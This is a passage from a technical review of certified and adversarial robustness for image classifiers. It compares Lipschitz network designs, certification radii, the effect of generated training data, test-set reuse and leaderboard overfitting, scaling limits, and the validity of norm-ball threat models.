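Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so developers bound each layer's constant, usually at 1, and multiply the bounds. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, explain that the product can greatly overestimate L, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal layers avoid this by preserving the length of every input. *LOT* (2022) introduced a layer that makes its weights orthogonal through an iterative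 calculation. Prach and Lampert's layer, AOL, rescales the weights so that the constant is at most 1, and training then brings them close to orthogonal. SLL uses a similar rescaling in a layer that also passes its input straight through.

The certificate is valid only if the bound on L is correct. If the developers assume L is 1 when it is 1.1, every radius comes out 10% too large. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that LOT's calculation failed to produce orthogonal weights from ordinary random starting values, even with five times the recommended number of steps. LOT normally starts from other values, so this doesn't show that its published scores are wrong. Brau and colleagues note that a common way of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early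 underestimates the constant and inflates the radius.

### Setting the trade-off with the loss

A Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins gives valid certificates with radii close to zero. Prach and Lampert therefore subtract a fixed offset from the correct label's score during training and apply the usual classification loss to the result. The loss is low only if the correct label still has the highest score after the subtraction. With L = 1, an offset of √2·r corresponds to a certified radius of r.

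They used r = 1 for their main results, then retrained their smallest CIFAR-10 network with other values. (They also scaled the loss's temperature, which controls how sharply it reacts to the margin, in proportion to the offset.)

| r | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
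| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Every row uses the same layers, but four different settings each have the best score in at least one column. The networks with r = 1/4 and r = 1 differ by 0.4 points at 36/255 and by 14.9 points at 108/255, so a paper that reported only 36/255 would make them look equivalent.

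Lai and colleagues use a loss that shrinks for images whose margin is already large, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the other images. The training that raised ACR in randomized smoothing did the opposite and focused on easy images. On a small CIFAR-10 network, replacing the usual loss with this one lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9% but raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%.

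### The ranking at three radii

Hu and colleagues compare their LipNeXt networks with eight earlier ones, all trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images. The table shows five of the earlier networks and both sizes of LipNeXt. Lai and colleagues developed BRONet.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT-20 | 18M | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| AOL Large | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
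| SLL X-Large | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

LOT-20 is 0.3 points ahead of AOL Large at 36/255 and 12.7 points behind at 108/255. Much of this gap probably comes from the loss rather than the layers. Prach and Lampert's smallest AOL network, trained with r = 1/4, scores within about three points of LOT-20 in every column.

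LipNeXt has the highest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 and 72/255. At 108/255, AOL is 3.1 points ahead of the smaller LipNeXt and 5.7 ahead of the larger one, and SLL also beats both. Hu and colleagues acknowledge AOL's lead but object that it comes with much lower clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy at the other radii. That trade-off is real, but AOL is still the best choice in this table for someone who needs a guarantee at 108/255.

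The larger LipNeXt beats the smaller one at 36/255 but does worse at the other two radii, a decline Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small training set. The smaller LipNeXt is the better evidence of progress in design. It has nearly the same size and clean accuracy as BRONet but beats BRONet by 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 points at the three radii, which a different trade-off would not easily explain.

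These rankings use certified accuracy, and at large radii the ranking by robust accuracy could be different. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a medium-sized BRONet. At 36/255, its certified accuracy was 69.9% and its accuracy under attack was 76.1%. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere in a 22-point range, which is wider than any gap in the table's last column.

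### Why these radii

The 36/255 radius began as an attempt to match the volume of an ℓ∞ ball, and researchers working on Lipschitz networks adopted it without a new argument. In Prach and Lampert's comparison, five earlier methods report only 36/255, and 72/255 and 108/255 appear only with a later variant of SOC, one of those five. Prach and Lampert added radius 1 as a reference for future work. They call medium and higher radii "more realistic" but don't say what attack they have in mind.

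Later papers justify their choice of radius by precedent. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which introduced LiResNet, describes 36/255 as the standard radius in prior work, and Lai and colleagues say they follow convention. Hu and colleagues note that work on Lipschitz networks usually uses 36/255 and work on randomized smoothing usually uses 1.

Among networks in the LipNeXt comparison trained without generated images, the best score at 36/255 has risen by 8.4 points since SLL, while the best score at 108/255 is still AOL's from 2022. One would expect this if researchers kept the designs that did well at the usual radius. It could also be because they wanted high clean accuracy, which favours small margins.

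### How much the extra images contribute

A diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training images can generate millions more. *LOT* had already reported that semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images, improves robustness. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* points out that generated images leak nothing about the test set, since the generator is trained only on the training set.

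Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the LiResNet architecture and trained each network with the same loss and the same 4 million generated images. Four of the layers also appear in the LipNeXt paper's list of earlier networks, so their scores can be compared across the two setups.

| Layer | Original network, 36/255 | Original network, 108/255 | Shared setup, 36/255 | Shared setup, 108/255 |
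|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 61.4% | 32.1% | 77.7% | 54.3% |
| SOC | 62.6% | 36.0% | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| LOT | 64.3% | 36.3% | 76.4% | 52.2% |
| SLL | 64.8% | 47.1% | 76.8% | 53.3% |

Cholesky, another layer in the shared setup, scored 76.6% at 36/255. SLL gained 12 points at 36/255 even though the new network has 83 million parameters, compared with 236 million in the original. This gain can't be attributed to the generated images alone, because the surrounding architecture, the loss and the training recipe also changed.

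The ranking of the layers also changed. Cayley and SOC had the lowest scores at 36/255 in their original networks but the highest in the shared setup. At 108/255, SLL led Cayley by 15 points in the original networks but trailed it by one in the shared setup. Most of the original differences must therefore have come from something other than the layers, although the shared setup wasn't fully equal. Memory limits restricted LOT to two convolutional layers in the main part of the network and Cayley to six, while SOC and SLL had twelve, so LOT may have come last because its network was shallower.

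Networks trained both with and without generated images give a better estimate of what the images add. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 6.0 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| BRONet | 5.6 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| LipNeXt, larger | 3.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 11.6 |

Even here, Lai and colleagues used larger batches and dropped a penalty on large weights when they added the images to LiResNet and BRONet. If the effects add up, the images account for roughly 8 of SLL's 12 points at a radius of 36/255, and everything else accounts for about 4.

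Papers have often changed the data and the design together. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) report a gain of up to 8.5 points from adding large dense layers to the network and generated images to the training set. The original LiResNet scored 66.9% at 36/255 without generated images. When Lai and colleagues reran the improved version, it scored 69.8% without generated images and 78.1% with them, so most of the improvement over the original came from the data.

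When trained with generated images, LipNeXt and all the networks in the shared setup exceed AOL's 49.0% at 108/255. Neither paper trained AOL on generated images, so it is unclear from these results whether AOL would have kept its lead.

Extra data will not raise scores indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. LiResNet gained only about 8 points at 36/255 when 4 million generated images were added to the original 50,000, an increase of more than six doublings. Either the returns diminish or generated images help less than real ones. Generated images do help larger networks, however. With them, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters beat the 256-million version at all three radii.

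### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

LipNeXt was designed to scale. Its training procedure moves directly from one nearly orthogonal set of weights to the next, and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch. The network combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its internal values by one position, which needs no parameters. One epoch on ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for a version with a billion parameters, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

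At radius 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters has 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy. LiResNet, the only earlier network in that comparison, has 8.2 points less certified accuracy and 18.8% clean accuracy. It has 51 million parameters, so LipNeXt's gain reflects scale as well as design. At 36/255, LipNeXt has 41.2% certified accuracy, compared with 37.6% for BRONet and 40.7% for a BRONet trained with generated images. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, and the one for 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy.

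Experiments on 400 of the ImageNet classes also support scaling. Making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped up to a depth of 64, but 128 layers did no better.

Most of the earlier designs have no ImageNet score, so it is hard to say whether their CIFAR-10 rankings predicted their ImageNet rankings. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* explains that networks with Cayley or SOC layers don't easily fit in memory with ImageNet-sized images. More of the designs have scores on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

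| Network | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL X-Large | 64.8% | 23.2% | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| LiResNet | 69.8% | 26.2% | 42.9% | 8.9% |
| BRONet | 70.6% | 29.0% | 42.5% | 12.1% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 71.2% | 32.0% | 45.9% | 15.2% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 73.2% | 35.0% | 43.3% | 18.0% |

At 36/255, the order is the same on both datasets. At 108/255, SLL falls from first to fourth and the larger LipNeXt rises from third to first. On ImageNet itself, only one comparison between earlier designs is possible, and it follows the same pattern. BRONet beats LiResNet at 36/255 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but at 108/255 it is slightly behind on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points ahead on ImageNet. This is limited evidence, especially as BRONet and LipNeXt both take their overall structure from LiResNet.

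CIFAR-10 was a poor guide to how much BRONet improved on LiResNet. With generated images, its lead at 36/255 was 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, or about 20 test images, and 2.3 points on ImageNet. Lai and colleagues had also changed part of the architecture for ImageNet. When they added their changes one at a time without generated images, the new loss added 1.3 points, a different pooling step 0.5 and the new layer 0.5, again totaling 2.3.

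## Reusing the same 10,000 test images

BRONet's 0.2-point lead over LiResNet on CIFAR-10 came to about 20 test images. Testing on 10,000 images gives only a rough estimate of a network's accuracy, so a lead that small would mean little even if every group had drawn its own test images. But all the groups use the same 10,000, and some look at the test scores while still choosing settings. This makes the published scores too high on average. A simple calculation gives a rough limit on the excess, and a few experiments have measured it.

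### How much selection can add

Suppose a network correctly classifies 60% of all the images it could be given. Its score on a random sample of 10,000 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or 0.49 percentage points. If a developer trains 100 such networks, all equally good and with unrelated errors, and publishes the best score, that score will be about 61.2%, because the highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean. On new images, the same network would score about 60%.

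The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 0.75 points for the best of 10 to about 1.9 points for the best of 10,000. It is the same whether one developer makes the attempts or many do. If 20 groups each test one network and only the highest score is published, that score will be about 0.9 points too high, even though no group did anything wrong.

These figures are close to a worst case for picking from a fixed list. If some of the networks are better than others, luck explains less of the winner's lead. But luck affects robustness scores more than clean accuracy scores, because the standard error is largest near 50%. At 97% clean accuracy, it is only 0.17 points.

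Training is a separate source of luck. Kaulen and colleagues found that the certified or clean accuracy of one setting could vary between training runs with a standard deviation of up to half a percentage point. Some of that variation reflects real differences between networks, since a lucky run can produce one that does better on any sample of images. Publishing the best run then overstates how well the method usually performs, even if the score is accurate for that network.

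### Shared mistakes and paired comparisons

Networks trained on the same images tend to fail on the same test images, which reduces the effect of selection. If the test set happens to be easy, every network's score rises, which gives a developer no reason to prefer one over another. Chance affects the choice only when it raises some networks' scores more than others'.

The excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two networks' successes and failures on individual images. If two networks are each 60% accurate and ρ = 0, one is right and the other wrong on 48% of the images. With ρ = 0.8, this falls to 9.6%, and the best of 100 networks looks 0.55 points too good instead of 1.2.

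*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make very similar predictions and showed, both in theory and in experiments, that this allows a test set to be reused more times before it becomes unreliable. Models can still improve despite this similarity, since two that agree on 85% of the images can differ by up to 15 percentage points in accuracy. Mao and colleagues report that certified models also make many of the same mistakes as one another.

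Shared mistakes also make it easier to tell two networks apart if they are compared image by image, which is called a paired comparison. Suppose network A gets 6,000 images right and network B gets 6,060. Treated as two separate estimates, the scores differ by 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.69, so the difference could easily be chance. But if the networks disagree on only 500 images, of which B gets 280 right and A gets 220, the other 9,500 have no bearing on which is better. If the networks were equally good, each would have an even chance of being right on any of the 500, and B's lead would have a standard error of √500, or about 22 images. Its actual lead of 60 images is 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that B is better.

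The same calculation shows that some published leads are weak. In CTBench, five of the six certified training methods scored between 35.11% and 35.41% at a radius of 8/255, and MTL-IBP led plain IBP by 13 images. That lead would be at least two standard errors only if the two networks disagreed on 42 or fewer of the 10,000 images, which is implausible for networks trained with different losses. A paired comparison requires no extra evaluation, but it does require the result for each image, and most papers report only totals.

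### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and can publish any of them. With ordinary training the choice hardly matters, because test performance usually keeps improving to the end. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that with adversarial training, test performance can get worse before the end. They measured robust error, the share of test images that a network gets wrong under a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while error on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried. On ImageNet, at 4/255, robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

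An 8-point rise is about 16 standard errors, so the early checkpoint really is more robust. Picking it is good practice, but doing so for only one of the methods being compared distorts the comparison. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had reported 43.4% robust error, which researchers saw as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on taking the checkpoint with the best test score. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint and tested with the same network design and attack, had a robust error of 42.3%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all the recent algorithms.

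All of these best checkpoints were chosen on the test set. To find out how much that inflated the scores, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images as a validation set, trained a smaller network, and picked the checkpoint that did best on the validation images. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint from the same run that did best on the test set. Both checkpoints had the same training data. The 0.2-point gap includes both the luck in the 46.7% figure and any harm from choosing on only 1,000 images, so neither can have been large.

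The 1,000 validation images were enough to choose a checkpoint, even though a score on that many images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Successive checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the noise when comparing them, and the differences that matter are several points. When two checkpoints are too close to distinguish on the validation set, picking the wrong one does little harm.

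### Tuning on the test set in certified training

Researchers in certified training openly tune on the test images. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, says it does so to comply with "seemingly standard practice". Kaulen and colleagues call the practice "clearly problematic" but followed it in their main comparison to match earlier work. They then repeated their CIFAR-10 search, choosing settings on a random 20% of the training images and scoring the chosen settings on the test set.

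At a perturbation size of 2/255, the Pareto front tuned on test images strictly dominated every front tuned on validation images, and at 8/255 it almost always did. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimated performance".

The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the test-tuned front consists of the settings with the best test scores. One would expect it to come out ahead on those images even if the other settings were just as good. The size of the gap is what matters, but Kaulen and colleagues show it only in plots and print no numbers for the validation-tuned fronts.

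The other reason is the training data. Setting aside 20% of the images leaves 40,000 to train on, and neither the paper nor its appendix says whether the final networks were retrained on all 50,000. If they weren't, they would have scored lower however the settings were chosen. Going from 40,000 images to 50,000 is about a third of a doubling, so at the rate that Brau and colleagues cite, about 5% per doubling, training without the extra images would lower the score by between 1 and 1.6 points. The plots can't separate this effect from that of selection, which could account for a similar amount. If 300 settings were equally good and their mistakes were unrelated, the best would score 1.4 points too high, though shared mistakes would reduce that.

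In one experiment, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* used only training data to choose α, which avoided tuning on the test images. The experiment covered MTL-IBP and the closely related CC-IBP, which uses α to blend the attacked and IBP margins instead of the two losses. It tried five values of α at each radius, training on 80% of the training images and comparing losses on the other 20%. It then retrained on the whole training set with the chosen value and evaluated the resulting model on the test images.

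| Radius | Method | α chosen on test set | Clean / certified | α chosen on validation set | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 80.09% / 63.78% | 0.01 | 79.95% / 63.70% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.004 | 80.11% / 63.24% | 0.007 | 79.26% / 63.33% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.71% / 35.27% | 0.5 | 53.62% / 35.11% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.5 | 53.35% / 35.44% | 0.3 | 57.15% / 33.84% |

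Tuning CC-IBP on the validation images gave the same α as tuning it on the test images. The small differences in its scores therefore come from retraining and from a shorter time limit for the verifier (600 seconds per image instead of 1,800). Differences of this size are to be expected, since four runs of CC-IBP at 8/255 had a standard deviation of 0.29 points in certified accuracy. For MTL-IBP, tuning on the validation images gave a different α at both radii, which raised one of clean and certified accuracy and lowered the other.

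In the same experiment, SABR retuned on validation images reached 79.69% clean and 63.33% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with its published 79.24% and 62.84%. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* lists SABR among the methods originally tuned on the test set, so more careful tuning on validation images gave better results here than the original tuning on test images.

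This experiment probably understates the problem, because it used held-out images to tune only α. The other settings, such as the penalty on large weights, had already been tuned on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues searched about a dozen settings at once, which makes a lucky score more likely. The two experiments suggest that test-set tuning adds between a tenth of a point and about one point to certified accuracy. That is too little to explain MTL-IBP's lead of more than 8 points over IBP at 2/255, but more than enough to produce the leads at 8/255. Test-set tuning also affects comparisons between methods less than it affects the scores themselves, as long as every method gets the same number of trials.

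### A new CIFAR-10 test set

Selection within one paper is easier to study than selection across a field. When researchers build on whatever scored well before, each design depends on earlier test scores, and designs may slowly come to fit the test images, which is called adaptive overfitting. The limit calculated for a fixed list of designs no longer applies.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested for overfitting to the original test images by collecting about 2,000 new ones. CIFAR-10 comes from a larger collection, Tiny Images, which files pictures under keywords. The researchers closely matched how often each keyword appeared in CIFAR-10, so stealth bombers, for instance, were as common among the new airplanes as among the old ones. One researcher picked candidates and another removed unsuitable ones, as in the original procedure.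 Nobody ran a classifier on the images until the set was complete. Researchers later called a test set from this project CIFAR-10.1.

All 30 classifiers tested did worse on the new images, by 4 to 15 points. Typical networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, and no model moved more than four places. Accuracy on the new images was close to a linear function of accuracy on the old ones, with a slope of 1.62, so a one-point gain on the old images went with a gain of about 1.6 points on the new ones. Adaptive overfitting should have had the opposite effect, with the latest models losing the most, because their designers had the most test scores to learn from.

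Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to a small difference they couldn't identify between the two sets of images. They ruled out several other explanations. Chance could account for only about a point. About 800 of the original test images were near-copies of training images, which could explain another point at most. Retuning one network for the new images recovered 0.6 points.

Their most direct check on overfitting reused the existing images. They divided the 50,000 training images into five parts and used each part in turn as the test set, moving the original test images into the training set. Accuracy was slightly higher on these new splits than on the official test set, whereas it should have been lower if years of selection had fitted the designs to the original test images. The best network scored between 97.2% and 97.4% on the new splits, compared with 97.1% on the official test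 set, and an older one scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, compared with 93.0%.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the study to ImageNet. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the old ones, and gains on the old images again came with larger gains on the new ones.

This is strong evidence that reuse did little damage to the ranking of ordinary classifiers, but both studies measured only clean accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also used the new images as a safeguard. It checked two unusual classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, again only for clean accuracy, and both did better than the linear relation predicted. For accuracy under attack, the best evidence here is the 0.2-point gap that Rice and colleagues found, but it concerns the choice of a checkpoint within one run, not a decade of published designs.

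A set of 2,000 images is also too small to rank certified training methods with close scores. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 points. Even in a paired comparison of two networks whose results differ on 5% of the images, the standard error of the difference would be half a point.

### Validation splits and hidden test sets

The simplest remedy, which Rice and colleagues urge, is to choose everything on a validation split and use the test set once. Selection still inflates the winner's validation score, but not its test score, because the test images played no part in the choice. For most settings, the developer can then retrain on the full training set, including the validation split, and lose nothing. The choice of checkpoint is harder to carry over because the best stopping point may shift when the training data changes.

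A validation split doesn't help with selection between papers. If a paper gets attention only when its test score beats the record, the record will be too high even if every group is careful. A fresh test set corrects this only until people start selecting papers by their scores on it. A hidden test set lasts longer. The competition site Kaggle, for example, publishes the test images but keeps the labels private, scores submissions on one part of the test set during the contest, and uses the rest for the final ranking.

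CIFAR-10's test labels are public, so a hidden test set would need new images. Its host could compute clean accuracy from a list of predicted labels, but measuring robustness would require the network itself, because the host would have to run an attack or a verifier on the hidden images, and verification can take days.

### The Ladder

A hidden test set still leaks information through the scores it returns. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that requires no machine learning. In a contest with two classes, the attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept guess agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the vote should score about 61%, although it is no better than a coin toss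 on new images. The excess over 50% grows with the square root of the number of submissions, much faster than it would from choosing the best entry in a fixed list.

Their remedy is to report less. The Ladder has a step size η and keeps the best score published so far. For each new submission it does the following:

1. It computes the submission's score on the hidden labels.
2. If the score beats the published best by more than η, it rounds the score to the nearest multiple of η and publishes that as the new best.
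3. Otherwise, it returns the old best again and reveals nothing else.

Here is a made-up run with a step of 0.5 points. The ordinary leaderboard shows the highest score so far.

| Submission | True accuracy | Test score | Ordinary leaderboard | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 60.7% | 60.9% | 60.5% |
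| 5 | 61.5% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| 6 | 61.5% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 62.0% |
| 7 | 61.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 62.0% |

Submissions 3 and 6 set records on the ordinary leaderboard by luck alone, and the Ladder counts neither as a record. It also doesn't count submission 7, a real improvement of 0.4 points, because it can miss any improvement smaller than the step.

Blum and Hardt prove that the published best stays close to the truth even if participants design each submission to exploit the earlier answers. With n test images, after t submissions, the probability that the Ladder's figure is off by more than ε + η is at most

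exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4t/η) + 1)

The proof works because the Ladder can change its answer only about 1/η times. A participant's later submissions can depend only on when those changes happened and what they showed, so the contest can go in only a limited number of ways. The usual statistical bound can then cover every classifier that might come up in any of them. With the best choice of η, the error scales as the cube root of log(tn)/n. Blum and Hardt also show that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log t / n).

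The guarantee is very loose for a test set the size of CIFAR-10's. With 10,000 images, 100 submissions, a step of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula allows an error of about 15 points. The number of submissions hardly matters, since 10,000 submissions raise the figure only to about 17 points. By comparison, a standard bound for 100 networks fixed in advance gives about 2 points.

The Ladder does far better in practice than its guarantee requires. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step, publishing a new score only if it beats the old one by more than one standard error in a paired comparison. In the earlier example, where two networks disagreed on 500 images, the step would be about 22 images. This version showed only a small bias under a voting attack adapted to exploit it. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the rankings were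 almost the same as Kaggle's. That contest had little overfitting to correct. The top entries made similar mistakes, and only two of the next nine differed significantly from the leader.

The guarantee weakens when participants have several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test images needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly as M/ε³ for M accounts. Ignoring constants, keeping the error below one percentage point would require a million images per account. Many research groups that share a test set and read one another's papers are in a similar position to one participant with many accounts.

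Blum and Hardt suggest that their result may explain why reusing a test set often does little harm. Researchers who use it only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. This explanation fits the findings of Recht and colleagues on ordinary classifiers. It fits certified training less well, because an automated search may choose each new setting using the exact test scores of the earlier ones. The half-point threshold that Kaulen and colleagues use does work much like the Ladder. With a half-point step and IBP's 35.28% as the first entry, a Ladder at 8/255 would not have recorded any of the later methods in CTBench as an improvement.

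## The norm ball as a stand-in for real attacks

New test images would reduce the effects of reusing the test set, but researchers would still test robustness within the same norm balls. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would give every image in each ball the original image's label. Some of those labels would be wrong, because changes of that size can occasionally make a horse look like a dog. The classifier might also fail on an image rotated by a few degrees.

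### How far scaling could raise the score

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked why robustness on CIFAR-10 was still an unsolved problem. They first measured how adversarial training improves with scale. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

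L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The exponents are 0.24 and 0.23, so making the network ten times larger removes only about 40% of the first term. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It falls as the generated images get better, and reaches 0.48 for a hypothetical generator whose images match real ones perfectly.

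They converted losses to accuracies by fitting a straight line, accuracy = 1.258 − 0.750·L. A loss of 0.48 gives 90%, which is the plateau they predict. They measured accuracy with a PGD attack that gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack. The same formulas give a plateau of about 84% with the best generator they had. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, almost a billion times the computation behind their best model. This would take 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs.

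The plateau depends partly on the choice of formula. A second fit, which treats image quality differently, gives a limit of 87%, and a third has no constant term and so never levels off. For 10²⁵ operations and images from one of the better generators, the three fits predict accuracies of about 80%, 79% and 88%. Nobody has trained a CIFAR-10 model at that scale, so the choice between the fits is open.

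The fits were more useful for short extrapolations. They implied that earlier developers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. A network with less than a third as many parameters as the previous leader beat it by 0.9 points with the same amount of training computation. The largest network, trained on 300 million different generated images, set a record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

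### What people saw in the attacked images

AutoAttack fooled that model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each labelled the attacked versions of these images and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. They worked in batches of 100 at their own convenience, so time pressure doesn't explain their mistakes.

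On average, people gave the original label to 64% of the attacked images, while GPT-4 did so for 44%. If the people had labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. This is the basis for the claim that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

That 10% is an error rate, though, and the same people also mislabeled at least a tenth of the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues also made a stricter count, in which an attacked image was valid if two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. This rule excluded 727 images as invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network.

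Removing the 727 images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The new score may be too generous, because AutoAttack stops at the first change that works, and a different change to the same image might have fooled the network while leaving the picture readable. There could also be an error in the other direction, because the raters never saw the images on which the attack failed. The norm balls around some of those images may contain pictures of something else that the network wrongly gives the original label.

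Three raters from one team is a small sample. Fort ran a similar, even less formal test, showing an audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes. The audience picked the same labels as the network.

### The record since 2024

The 73.71% model still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. The leaderboard lists a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that model, but it ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. An attack that used an approximate gradient for the added operation cut MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, 0.6 points below that of the original model. On another leading network, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but accuracy fell to 68.94% under the adapted attack. In both cases, MeanSparse raised the standard score but lowered the best available estimate of robustness.

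In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a result missing from the April 2026 leaderboard. They used a vision transformer, a type of network that had previously needed large datasets to do well. The score is probably about right, because this was an ordinary adversarially trained model and AutoAttack has been accurate for that kind. They claimed a gain of 3.9 points over the earlier 71.07% record, but the lead over 73.71% is 1.3 points. Much of the gain came from longer training, as the same network scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the data and 74.97% after 10,000.

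### Two opposite errors

A norm ball should contain the changes that leave the true label alone, and no others. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how a ball can fail to do this. For every image, some smallest change turns it into a picture of something else. If the radius is larger than that change, the ball includes images with a different true label, and a classifier that gives the original label on the whole ball gets them wrong. The paper calls such an image an invariance adversarial example, because the classifier's answer stays the same when it should change. If the radius is smaller, the ball leaves out harmless changes, and a classifier with a perfect score can still fail on those.

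Shrinking the ball excludes more of the changes that alter what a picture shows, but also more of those that don't, and often no radius separates the two. If a CIFAR-10 picture has a vertical edge from top to bottom, with all colour values at 40 on one side and 200 on the other, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along the edge by 160/255, which is 20 times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 length of the change is about 1,570/255, more than 40 times the usual limit of 36/255. The shifted picture still shows the same object. Tramèr and colleagues give an example from ImageNet in which an ℓ2 change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

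A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding a perfect one is provably as hard as classification. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could label an image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

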